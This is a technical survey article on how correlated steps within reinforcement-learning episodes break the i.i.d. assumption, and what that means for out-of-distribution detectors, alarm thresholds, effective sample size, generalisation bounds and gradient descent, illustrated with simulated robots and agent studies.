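# Violations of the i.i.d. assumption in sequential decision-making and out-of-distribution detection

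## The i.i.d. assumption, episodes and out-of-distribution detection

Most learning theory, and most software for spotting unfamiliar inputs, assumes that observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that no observation carries information about any other and all come from the same probability distribution. Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Learning from many trajectories*, describe this as the most common setup in statistical learning theory. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that system developers also tend to assume that training, testing and run-time data all come from one distribution, which is called the closed-world assumption.

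A machine that acts over many steps does not produce independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data. A walking robot's posture now is close to its posture a twentieth of a second ago, and where it puts its foot affects what its sensors will read next. A language-model agent working through a long task reads its own earlier output at every turn. This dependence affects how such systems learn and how often they fail. It also affects out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which are meant to flag conditions that no longer match the training data.

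### Independence, identical distribution and exchangeability

Two random quantities are independent when learning the value of one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. They are identically distributed when every value is as probable for one as for the other. Ten tosses of one coin have both properties, even if the coin is biased, because a coin with a 70% chance of heads has that chance on every toss, whatever came before. Tossing ten differently weighted coins once each gives results that are independent but not identically distributed.

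Exchangeability is a weaker property than i.i.d. A sequence is exchangeable when every reordering of it is equally probable. All i.i.d. sequences are exchangeable, but some exchangeable sequences are not independent. For example, if we draw two balls without replacement from an urn containing three red balls and two blue ones, the draws are dependent, because after a red ball the chance of another red falls from 3/5 to 2/4. But red then blue has probability 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10, and blue then red has the same probability, 2/5 × 3/4 = 3/10, so the draws are exchangeable.

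Daily temperatures have none of these properties. Warm days tend to follow warm days, and January's distribution differs from July's. A decent informal test of exchangeability is whether people can tell a sequence from a shuffled copy, and anyone could do so with a year of temperature readings. The record of an agent at work looks much more like the temperature series than the coin or the urn.

### Agents, policies and episodes

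The vocabulary for such records comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards how to act. At each time step the agent observes a state and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and the next state.

*Ant*, a simulated four-legged robot in the Gymnasium library of test environments, is a convenient example. The robot is 75 cm tall, weighs just under a kilogram and has to walk forward. Its observed state is a list of 105 numbers: 13 for the height and orientation of the torso and the angles of the joints, 14 for velocities and 78 for external forces on the body parts. An action is a set of eight torques, two per leg. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds. At each step, the reward is the robot's forward speed, plus one point if it stays healthy, minus penalties for large torques and hard contacts. By default,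 a run stops after 1,000 steps (50 seconds), or earlier if the height of the torso leaves the range from 0.2 to 1.0 metres.

The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it has observed. An episode, called a "rollout" in robotics papers, is one complete run of the task, and the horizon, T, is the number of steps in it. A transition is the record of a single step and consists of a state, the action taken in it and the state that follows. A trajectory, written τ, is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards from one episode.

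The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a rule p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. Its defining restriction, the Markov property, is that the current state and action contain everything relevant to predicting the next state, so that earlier history adds nothing. The probability of a trajectory is then a product:

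p(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The Markov property does not make the steps independent, because every factor after the first is conditional on the previous state. If the Ant's torso is 0.6 metres up and rising at one metre per second, it will be near 0.65 metres at the next step. A prediction based only on the robot's overall distribution of heights would be less accurate.

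The policy also appears throughout the product, so changing the policy changes the distribution of trajectories. The reinforcement-learning course notes *Introduction* treat this as the basic difference from classical statistics, where the data come from a fixed distribution whatever the learner decides. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) apply this to detection in *OOD-RL-Bench*, noting that an image classifier usually receives its test inputs from outside, while a deployed policy helps to generate its own future inputs.

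### What an out-of-distribution detector does

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, posed the detection problem for classifiers as predicting whether a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data. They had a practical reason, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave its chosen digit a probability of 91% when they fed it random noise. For agents, *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the task more broadly, as identifying whether an environment differs from the one used in training. For the Ant, the difference could be a slippery floor, a stiff joint or a half-second sensor delay.

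To build most detectors, an engineer records trajectories under normal conditions and fits the detector to those alone. At run time the detector assigns each step t an anomaly score z(t), with higher values for steps less like the normal data. One very simple score is the distance between the current state and the average normal state. When the score exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The threshold usually comes from the normal data too. Mittag and colleagues set it at a high percentile of the normal scores for most of their detectors, and at the highest score on normal data held back from fitting for one.

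One of the three quantities that describe how well this works is the false alarm rate, the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed. It is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per step or per episode. A rate of 1% per step means an average of ten steps with alarms in each of the Ant's normal 1,000-step walks. The per-episode rate, the share of normal walks with at least one alarm, could then be anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending on how the alarms cluster.

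Detection delay is the time between a change and the first alarm after it. Mittag and colleagues count an episode with no alarm as if the alarm had come at the last step. A lower threshold shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this tradeoff with a simulated stream of noisy readings whose mean shifts at step 500 by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the detector, which accumulates evidence over time, caught the shift 60 steps late, which would be three seconds for the Ant. With a threshold of 1, it would have reacted sooner but also raised a false alarm at step 112. A delay figure is therefore hard to interpret alone. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector that raises an alarm immediately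 on every run is useless, even though its detection time is excellent.

The third quantity, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not require choosing a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it as the probability that a random abnormal case scores higher than a random normal one. Suppose three normal cases score 1, 2 and 4, and two abnormal cases score 3 and 5. The abnormal case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A score unrelated to abnormality has an AUROC of 0.5. Because AUROC measures only ranking, it does not show where to put the threshold or how long an alarm will take. "Case" can again mean a step or an episode.

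Earlier detectors for reinforcement learning mostly applied their decision rule to one step's score at a time, according to *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. Similarly, *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020), a review of the wider field, observes that most models, shallow or deep, assume that abnormality is i.i.d. across data instances. A stiff robot joint does not fit that assumption, because a joint that is stiff at one step is still stiff at the next.

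### Where independence enters the calculations

The assumption does its work inside a few standard calculations, and each goes wrong differently when the data are consecutive steps.

The i.i.d. assumption helps justify using average error on training data to predict average error on new data. For a single predictor fixed in advance, with errors between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says the probability that the two averages differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²), where N is the number of independent examples. (A predictor chosen because it fits the data needs a similar but looser bound.) With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 1.3%. If the 1,000 examples are instead the steps of one walk, they are correlated. Tu and colleagues describe the usual rule of thumb for processes that gradually forget their past: N correlated examples count as about N/τ_mix independent ones,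 where τ_mix, the mixing time, is roughly the number of steps the forgetting takes. With a mixing time of 50 steps, the walk would count as 20 independent examples. The bound would then be 1.8, which tells us nothing because a probability can never exceed 1.

Thresholds set from past scores rely on a different argument, about ranks. Suppose an engineer has 99 scores from normal operation and a new normal score arrives. If all 100 are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to hold any rank. A threshold at the 95th-lowest of the 99 old scores therefore gives a false alarm with probability 5/100, whatever the shape of the distribution. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for setting thresholds with guaranteed error rates, builds on this argument. The argument needs only exchangeability, so it holds for the urn but not for consecutive steps. If the Ant's score creeps upward during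 a normal walk, the score at step 100 will very probably exceed all 99 before it, and a false alarm that should have had a 5% chance becomes nearly certain. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) encounters this problem with a robot failure detector, because the basic guarantee requires i.i.d. samples and the successive states and actions of a trajectory are not i.i.d.

The largest errors come from multiplying probabilities across steps. With the 1% per-step false alarm rate, if alarms at different steps were independent, the chance of a normal 1000-step walk without any alarm would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.00004, and practically every normal walk would set off the detector. At the other extreme, one normal walk in a hundred might score above the threshold at every step while the other 99 never do, in which case the per-step and per-episode rates would both be 1%.

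Evidence of a real change multiplies in the same way. Suppose a certain sensor reading is twice as likely with a stiff joint as with a healthy one. Ten independent readings of this kind favour the stiff joint by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. If the ten readings are near copies of each other, taken within half a second, they favour it by little more than 2 to 1. The detector in the example from Xie and colleagues sums the logarithms of such ratios, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. The classical theory behind it assumes that observations are i.i.d. before the change and i.i.d. after it.

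### The step and the episode as units

These calculations can use whole episodes, rather than steps, as the unit of data. Much of the work on the problem takes this approach because separate episodes can often be treated as independent draws, even though the steps within them cannot.

The case for treating episodes as i.i.d. is strong in simulation. According to Gymnasium's *MuJoCo* page, Ant is one of several environments in which each episode starts from a fixed state plus fresh random noise. If the policy doesn't change, episodes are independent draws from the same distribution of trajectories. Tu and colleagues distinguish many separate chains, with a reset between them, from a single long chain. Learning from a single chain is generally impossible unless the influence of past states fades over time, whereas resets make the chains independent of one another, however strongly the steps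 within each chain depend on each other.

A detector can use the same structure by reducing each episode to one number, most often its highest anomaly score. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, do this for a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. They acknowledge that the time steps are correlated and so not exchangeable, but argue that a threshold on one statistic per trajectory remains valid if the trajectories are exchangeable. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) states the assumption explicitly for a controller that must estimate its own state. The calibration runs and the future run must be exchangeable as whole sequences, but the errors within a run may depend on each other in any way. The resulting guarantee is an average over runs, so the error rate may differ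 between states and between trajectories.

Counting episodes instead of steps also makes the sample much smaller. Mittag and colleagues fit their detectors on 30 normal trajectories of up to 500 steps each, which gives as many as 15,000 steps but only 30 episodes. By the rank argument, a threshold at the highest of the 30 episode scores gives a false alarm in one normal episode out of 31, about 3%, and none of the other scores can guarantee a lower rate.

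Episodes on physical machines are only approximately independent. Ward and colleagues list changing environments, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons why a guarantee from calibration data may not strictly hold in deployment. The i.i.d. assumption also fails when a policy continues to train between episodes or an agent carries notes from one task into the next.

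## How dependence arises within an episode

The steps of an episode differ from i.i.d. draws for five reasons: the state carries over from one step to the next, the agent's actions affect what it observes later, the task passes through phases, some hidden quantity stays constant for the whole episode, and disturbances last for more than one step. These usually occur together, but they violate different parts of the i.i.d. assumption, and longer episodes help with some of them but hardly at all with others.

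### States that persist and observations the agent selects

An Atari console draws 60 frames a second, so a ball or a spaceship moves only slightly from one frame to the next. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to play seven Atari games from the screen image. They noted that reinforcement learning typically produces sequences of highly correlated states.

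The usual measure of this persistence is autocorrelation, the correlation between values of the same quantity at different times. At lag 1, it compares each value with the one just before it. Zero means no linear relation, and a value near 1 means that the quantity changes slowly. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) measured it for 66 quantities computed turn by turn in 202 conversations between people and chatbots. The averages ranged from −0.39 to 0.92. Running totals had the highest autocorrelation because each total includes the previous one, while quantities that record only the latest change generally had low autocorrelation. One of the four users supplied 79% of the turns, so the exact figures may not apply to other conversations, but the same ordering appeared in three public dialogue collections.

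States within an episode are not independent, because each state is close to the last. They may still be identically distributed once the machine has run for long enough. Early in an episode, however, the distribution still changes from step to step. The simulated Ant robot, for example, always begins in nearly the same pose, and its states spread out only gradually.

An agent's actions change what it sees next, whereas reading a thermometer does not change tomorrow's weather, even though the readings are also autocorrelated. Under a fixed policy, this effect adds another dependence between early and late steps, and it allows the policy's mistakes to alter its later inputs. When the policy changes, the samples are no longer identically distributed either. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, the training samples come mostly from the left-hand side while moving left looks best, then shift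 to the right if moving right becomes the best action.

### Task phases and the HalfCheetah measurements

A robot that moves an object has to reach for it, grasp it, lift it, transport it and put it down. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark for factory robots, classifies failures by the first of these phases that the robot did not complete. The readings that matter differ between phases. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) compares methods for segmenting a demonstration from which a robot learns to grasp a box. One method needed an error threshold of 10 mm to be accurate once the robot was touching the box, but with that threshold it divided the approach through free space into unnecessary segments.

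Phases break identical distribution because step 10 and step 400 belong to different parts of the task. If every episode changed phase at exactly the same step, the fluctuations around each phase's average could still be independent. But the timing usually varies, which makes neighbouring steps alike, so independence fails too. The agent may also be unable to tell which phase it is in. *SAGE* (2025) treats the stage of a button-pressing task as a hidden state because the camera image and the robot's sense of its own position only partly reveal it.

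Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far one agent's rewards depart from i.i.d. data. They trained the agent on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional cheetah that has to run as fast as possible, then stopped all learning and recorded its rewards over 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. They split each episode into 40 intervals of 25 steps and averaged the reward in each. This gave them 10,000 values per interval, so they could estimate the variance of each interval and the correlation between any two without assuming anything about how steps relate.

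The variance of the cheetah's rewards kept changing until the end of the episode and was highest in the later parts. It would have levelled off if the cheetah had settled into a steady gait. Correlations between rewards lasted for hundreds of steps. They depended on the starting time as well as the gap, so the correlation between steps 100 and 300 could differ from that between steps 600 and 800. An ordinary autocorrelation function cannot represent this because it has only one value per gap. Greenberg and Mannor kept the full table of correlations and used it to build a test for falling rewards.

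Averaging over 25 steps probably makes the correlations look stronger than they are between single steps, because it removes short-lived noise. Averaging alone could not create a correlation between intervals hundreds of steps apart. HalfCheetah is not an extreme case. In Pendulum, where the agent must keep a pendulum upright, Greenberg and Mannor found that the variance of the reward at some steps could be about 100,000 times the variance at others.

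### Hidden variables and lasting disturbances

Suppose the Ant's mass differs from one episode to the next but stays the same within each. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) models this case with a hidden parameter θ, which is drawn from a fixed prior distribution for each episode and stays constant throughout it. The transition rule becomes p(s′ | s, a, θ). The process is an ordinary Markov decision process if θ is known, but to an observer who doesn't know θ, steps far apart remain correlated, because a heavy robot that is slow at step 10 is still slow at step 900.

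For a language-model agent, the user's request can have the same effect, since a vague request makes every step harder. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with two steps that depend on one fair coin. Both steps succeed if the coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. Each step has a 1/2 chance of success, so treating the steps as independent gives the whole task a 1/4 chance, but the true chance is 1/2.

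A hidden variable makes the steps of an episode dependent but can leave them identically distributed. Averaged over all possible masses, step 10 may have the same distribution as step 900. If the steps are i.i.d. given the mass, they are also exchangeable, like the draws from the urn. Comparing the record of one episode with a shuffled copy would then not reveal this dependence, so it is easy to miss.

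Comparing episodes can provide evidence of a component that stays fixed within each one. In Schessl's conversations, 40% of the variation in a label for manipulative replies lay between conversations. With a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.35, which is typical for that label, turn-to-turn persistence alone would produce a share of about 3.5%. Schessl offers the 3.5% figure only as an illustration, and the comparison does not prove that each conversation has a fixed component. But one metric's correlation with the label across all turns fell from 0.186 to 0.024 after Schessl subtracted each conversation's averages.

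Disturbances can last for a whole episode or for part of one. The example in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* is a smudge on a robot's camera lens, which causes a series of systematic errors where ordinary sensor noise would cause random ones. Earlier benchmarks had added i.i.d. noise or made a change that did not vary with time, such as different gravity. The 2024 benchmark uses autoregressive noise instead:

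Y(t) = φ × Y(t−1) + ε(t)

Each disturbance is φ times the previous one plus a new random amount ε. With φ = 0.95, the value in the paper's illustrations, about half of a disturbance remains after 14 steps.

After running for a while, noise of this kind has the same distribution at every step, so it violates only independence. Gradual heating, or a smudge that appears halfway through an episode, also violates identical distribution. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) tests vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn images and instructions into robot movements, on simulated arms whose joints warm up as they work. In one scenario, friction rises from 1.5 to 2 times its baseline over the episode. In another, backlash, the slack in the gears, grows from 5 to 15 times its baseline.

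### How many independent observations an episode is worth

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as a given number of dependent ones. For estimating an average from n steps, *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), a paper on fluid simulations, gives the general formula

n_eff = n / (1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/n) × ρ(k)),

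where ρ(k) is the autocorrelation at a gap of k steps and the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1. The formula assumes that ρ depends only on the gap, so it would be no more than a rough guide for HalfCheetah.

For first-order autoregressive noise, ρ(k) = φᵏ. In a long record the sum comes close to φ/(1 − φ), and the formula simplifies to

n_eff ≈ n × (1 − φ) / (1 + φ).

A thousand steps at φ = 0.95 are therefore equivalent to 1,000 × 0.05/1.95, or about 26, independent observations. Error bars computed as if the steps were independent would be too narrow by a factor of about six. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) uses the same approximation to make learning experiments comparable. Obtaining 2,000 effective observations required 3,000 raw ones at an autocorrelation of 0.2 and 18,000 at 0.8.

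A component shared by the whole episode behaves differently. If every pair of steps has the same correlation ρ, however far apart they are, the general formula becomes

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

If every pair of steps in an episode has correlation ρ = 0.1, a thousand steps have an effective sample size of 1,000/100.9, or about 10. The effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, so making the episode longer barely helps.

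| Steps in one episode | Worth at φ = 0.95 | Worth with a shared correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | about 26 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | about 256 | 10.0 |

More episodes help. *Efficient design of geographically-defined clusters with spatial autocorrelation* (2020) gives the corresponding formula for people sampled in J separate groups of n, which is J × n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ). If we treat episodes as groups, ten runs of 100 steps are worth about 92 independent observations, compared with 10 for a single run of 1,000.

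All of this concerns the average over every possible episode. If we want only the average for this Ant, with its particular mass, the shared component is part of the answer, and a long episode is useful.

Effective sample size also depends on which statistic one computes. Schessl gives the example of a 200-turn conversation, with a metric whose autocorrelation is 0.8 and a label whose autocorrelation is 0.33. For the metric's average, the turns are worth about 22 independent ones. For the correlation between metric and label, the formula uses the product of the two autocorrelations, 0.264, in place of φ, and the turns are worth about 116. Even this smaller correction raised the p-value from 0.034 to 0.11, so the correlation was no longer significant.

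In the real data, however, this correction alone would not have overturned any of the 65 associations that passed a conventional screening. When Schessl resampled whole conversations, which also accounts for differences between them, only 35 remained significant. The comparison does not isolate the cause, but one would expect this result if differences between conversations mattered more than persistence from turn to turn.

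### Mixing time

Mixing time measures how long a process takes to become nearly independent of its past. Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) use the conventional definition in *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times*. The mixing time is the smallest h at which, from every possible starting state, the distribution of the state after h steps and the long-run distribution differ by at most 1/4 in the probability they give to any event, though other thresholds are possible. In the autoregressive example with φ = 0.95, the correlation with the starting value falls below 1% after 90 steps.

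The rule of thumb that a record provides one independent example per mixing time comes from a technique called blocking. As *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) explains, blocking divides the record into chunks one mixing time long and can use only one data point from each.

Riemer and colleagues stress that mixing time depends on the policy as well as the environment. A cleaning robot might work in two rooms joined by a narrow door. If it seldom goes through the door, the room it started in helps predict where it is for a long time, and a policy that crossed more often would mix faster. The mixing time is at least half the longest average travel time between any two states, so if the robot needs 600 steps on average to get from one far corner to the other, its mixing time is at least 300. Riemer and colleagues prove that, in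 a broad class of environments, mixing times grow polynomially as the environment gets larger, whether it gains more such bottlenecks or larger regions between them.

An episode with a fixed hidden parameter never mixes. A heavy Ant stays heavy throughout, so its distribution of states never approaches that of a light one, and the travel time from "heavy" to "light" is infinite. Riemer and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. An Ant of a given mass may mix quickly, but its average speed then settles at the value for that mass, and only a new episode with a different mass adds information about other masses.

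### When episodes depend on each other

Some of a physical machine's condition carries over from one episode to the next. *Lessons Learned from Real-World Experiments with DyRET* (2019) reports that a walking robot's joints perform worse as the motors heat up, so always testing candidate gaits in the same order could bias the results. According to *Physical AI* (2026), the same command can have a different result after pads wear or a camera mount shifts. *CLIFT* (2026), which evaluates humanoid robots, notes that real trials cannot be reset to identical states, and that small differences in object placement, lighting or wear can change the difficulty considerably.

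To limit the effect of drift, *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) runs every version of a policy from one starting condition, in random order, before moving to the next condition. Any drift in lighting, wear or the operator's attention then affects the versions about equally. This makes the comparison fairer but does not make consecutive trials independent, so a threshold calibrated on one afternoon's trials may still be wrong a month later.

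Seasonal change causes the same problem more slowly. *Development of a Soft Actor Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2021) describes a controller for a large office building, trained on Rome's climate from April to June and then run for a working week in September. It still used 2.7% less energy than a conventional rule-based controller and kept the building comfortable, but the paper concludes that its ability to generalise to new seasons is limited. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (2020) models similar changes, such as those in weather and terrain, with hidden parameters that change between episodes.

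Episodes can also share a setting. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that three measures of behaviour had correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 between sessions in the same code repository. By the formula for a shared component, even an unlimited number of sessions in one repository would provide only as much information as about 6 to 12 independent ones.

When a policy keeps learning, its updates make later episodes depend on earlier ones, and the distribution of episodes shifts as its behaviour changes. A language-model agent can produce a similar effect without training if it keeps its files and conversation history. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 40 tasks in one continuous session and compared the results with those from the same tasks done in fresh sessions. In one continuous session, an agent wrote a script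 that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then reused the script, with its hidden limit, in later tasks. Across three models, runs with fixed-limit scripts succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs with scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything. This comparison is observational, so the scripts may not explain the whole gap.

The average success rate can hide such dependence. On a set of software-repair tasks, GPT-5.4's average was only 0.2 percentage points lower in continuous sessions than in fresh ones, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. That would happen if each session's history helped with some tasks and hurt with others.

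## Training on correlated steps

Correlation between steps causes two problems in training. It makes a model's average error on past data a less reliable estimate of its error on new data, and it disrupts the updates by which most models learn. The standard mathematical treatment of the first problem discards most of the data, which is needlessly pessimistic for some common tasks. In reinforcement learning, experience replay is a practical remedy for the second problem, although some recent algorithms don't use it.

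### Where Hoeffding's inequality needs independence

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between a predictor's average error on n examples and its expected error. Suppose each error lies between 0 and 1, and let Dᵢ be the amount by which error i exceeds its expected value. For any positive number s,

P(D₁ + … + Dₙ ≥ nε) ≤ exp(−snε) × E[exp(sD₁) × … × exp(sDₙ)].

The proof then replaces the expectation of the product with a product of expectations:

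E[exp(sD₁) × … × exp(sDₙ)] = E[exp(sD₁)] × … × E[exp(sDₙ)].

Each factor on the right is at most exp(s²/8). Setting s = 4ε gives the bound exp(−2nε²), and doubling it covers deviations in both directions. For a fixed probability of failure, ε therefore shrinks as 1/√n.

The second equation generally fails for dependent data. Suppose ten errors are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so every D is +½ or −½, and let s = 2. If the errors are independent, both sides are about 77. If they are ten copies of a single error, the product is still about 77, but the left-hand side is about 11,013 because the deviations never cancel.

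Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's lemma for general Markov chains and its applications to statistical learning*, proved a version for Markov chains that have settled into their long-run distribution. The bound becomes

2 × exp(−2nε² × (1 − λ)/(1 + λ)),

where λ is the largest correlation that any function of one state can have with any function of the next. For first-order autoregressive Gaussian noise, λ equals φ. At φ = 0.95, a thousand steps count as about 26, the same number that the effective-sample-size formula gives. *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains* (2026) reaches the same inequality by a shorter route but does not improve its dependence on λ.

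### Blocking

The inequality above applies to a predictor fixed in advance. Training picks a predictor because it fits the data, so the bound has to hold for every candidate at once. The usual method for dependent data is blocking, which Sergei Bernstein introduced in 1927. *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences* (Yu, 1994) used blocking to extend classical results to dependent sequences. *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh) used it to derive a bound that one can partly compute from the data.

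The method uses a coefficient β(k) to measure how fast the past loses its influence. This coefficient is the largest change that knowing the past makes to the probability of any event at least k steps later, averaged over possible pasts. The sequence must be stationary, meaning that its distribution does not depend on the time step.

For a record of 10,000 steps and blocks of 100, the argument runs as follows:

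1. Cut the record into 100 consecutive blocks and separate the odd-numbered blocks from the even-numbered ones. Each set has 50 blocks, with gaps of 100 steps between them.
2. Replace the 50 blocks of one set with 50 independent blocks that have the same internal distribution. This changes the probability of any event by at most 49 × β(100).
3. Treat the average error within each block as a single observation, and apply the i.i.d. theory to 50 observations.
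4. Do the same for the other set and add the two failure probabilities.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's expected error is then at most its average training error, plus a term for the richness of the set of candidates, plus

√(ln(2/δ′) / (2 × 50)), where δ′ = δ − 98 × β(100).

At δ = 0.05 and with negligible β(100), this last term is 0.19, compared with 0.014 for 10,000 independent observations. The richness term, which measures how well the candidates can fit random noise, must also be calculated for 50 observations. This weakens the theoretical guarantee, though the learner still trains on all 10,000 steps.

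The bound also requires β(100) to be below 0.05/98, or about 0.0005. For autoregressive noise with φ = 0.95, β(100) is about 0.0019, so blocks of 100 are too short. Blocks of 125 barely meet the requirement, leaving 40 observations and a last term of 0.26. For one fixed predictor on the same record, the inequality of Fan and colleagues gives 0.085, so blocking itself loosens the bound considerably.

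Bounds are much weaker when dependence fades slowly. Mohri and Rostamizadeh derive a bound for one family of classifiers when β(k) falls as a power of k. If β(k) falls as 1/k², the slowest-shrinking term of the bound falls as n^(−1/8), where n is the number of steps. Halving that term takes 256 times as much data, compared with four times under independence. If dependence fades exponentially, shorter blocks suffice. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) gives a bound for deep networks trained by gradient descent in which n/(ln n)² replaces n, so 10,000 steps count as about 118.

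*Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) objects that β is often unknown and hard to estimate from data. Stationarity is also a strong assumption for agents. For instance, the variance of the rewards in HalfCheetah was still changing at the end of the episode.

Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, point out that earlier work assumed test points were independent of the training data. That assumption suits a robot starting a new episode. But when a robot must predict the next second of the episode it has just learned from, the test points depend on the training data. Mohri and Rostamizadeh's bounds also cover this case.

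### When correlated steps cost little

Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, showed that correlated data often slows least-squares regression only at first. Their model is Y(t) = f(X(t)) + W(t), where W(t) is noise and the learner has to find f. For example, the learner might predict a robot's next state from its current one, so that Y(t) = X(t+1). After an initial stretch of data called the burn-in, the expected error shrinks as fast as it would with independent inputs, up to constant factors. Mixing time affects only the length of the burn-in.

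This works because the noise can be uncorrelated even when the inputs are correlated. If W(t) has mean zero whatever happened before, the noise averages out over the steps even while the inputs change slowly. Training can then rule out wrong predictors as long as any candidate that differs from f on average also differs noticeably from it along the recorded trajectory.

The theorem has several conditions. The loss is the squared error, the true f is among the candidates, and the noise has mean zero given the past. The process must forget its past to some extent, though it may do so more slowly than exponentially. Finally, if g is the difference between a candidate and f, then

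average of g⁴ ≤ C × (average of g²)^α, with α greater than 1.

This condition prevents a candidate from being almost right in nearly every state but badly wrong in a few rare ones, which a single trajectory might never visit. Any process with finitely many states satisfies the condition if the probability of each state never falls below some minimum.

Ziemann and Tu tested the prediction on a simulated nonlinear system with 25 state variables. They also built a dataset with the same distribution at each time step but no correlation, by running a fresh simulation for every data point. As the records grew longer, the error from the single trajectory approached the error from the independent data. This took longer when the system's persistence parameter, ρ, was 0.99 than when it was 0.9. Their proven bound on the burn-in is very loose. It grows with the sixth power of 1/(1 − ρ), so raising ρ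 from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it about a million times larger. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (2024) extends the result to wider classes of functions, still for squared error.

Separate episodes can remove the need for mixing. For linear regression with n input variables and m episodes of T steps, Tu and colleagues proved that when m is at least on the order of n, the worst-case error is proportional to n/(mT), as if all mT steps were independent. This result requires that the inputs vary enough in every direction and that test episodes be no longer than training episodes. With fewer training episodes, the worst-case error is larger by a factor of about n/m. A linear model of the Ant's 105 observed variables trained on 21 episodes could therefore have roughly five times the error of one trained on as many independent steps as those episodes contain.

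*Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* extends this beyond squared error to maximum-likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the recorded trajectories most probable. For 30 trajectories of 500 steps with a mixing time of 50, counting only trajectories gives a sample size of 30, and dividing the total number of steps by the mixing time gives 300. The 2025 result allows all 15,000 steps to count, and it also covers processes that never mix. It requires that the true distribution belong to the model being fitted and that later steps keep adding information about every parameter. The second condition would fail when estimating the spread of masses across a population of Ants.

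Independent trajectories still have an advantage when nearby steps contain mostly the same information. *Learning Hamiltonians from Trajectory Data with Kernel Methods* (2026) tested this split in an experiment on learning a physical system's equations of motion. The total stayed at 400 observations, divided into anything from 400 trajectories with one observation each to 25 trajectories with 16 each. With the midpoint method, one of those tested, the error rose steadily as the trajectories became fewer and longer. The paper attributes this to poorer coverage of the possible states.

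### Gradient descent on a stream of steps

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes a model's parameters w a little after each example:

w ← w − α × g(w),

where g is the gradient of the loss on that example and α is the step size. With independent examples, g equals the gradient of the expected loss on average, whatever the current w. On a correlated stream, w already reflects the last few states, and the current state resembles them. The update is then no longer an unbiased estimate of the one that the learner wants.

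Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020), in *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, worked out how correlation between steps affects the error of linear regression on T steps of a Markov chain with d inputs, noise variance σ² and mixing time τ. The effect depends on whether the noise is independent of the input. The noise depends on the input when, for example, a linear model is too simple for the system, because the model's errors then persist for as long as the states that cause them.

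| Noise | Best achievable error due to noise | SGD with a constant step size | Method that comes close to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| May depend on the input | τσ²d/T | Can settle away from the best fit | Use one step in every τ or so |
| Independent of the input | σ²d/T | Can be as high as τσ²d/T | Parallel SGD |

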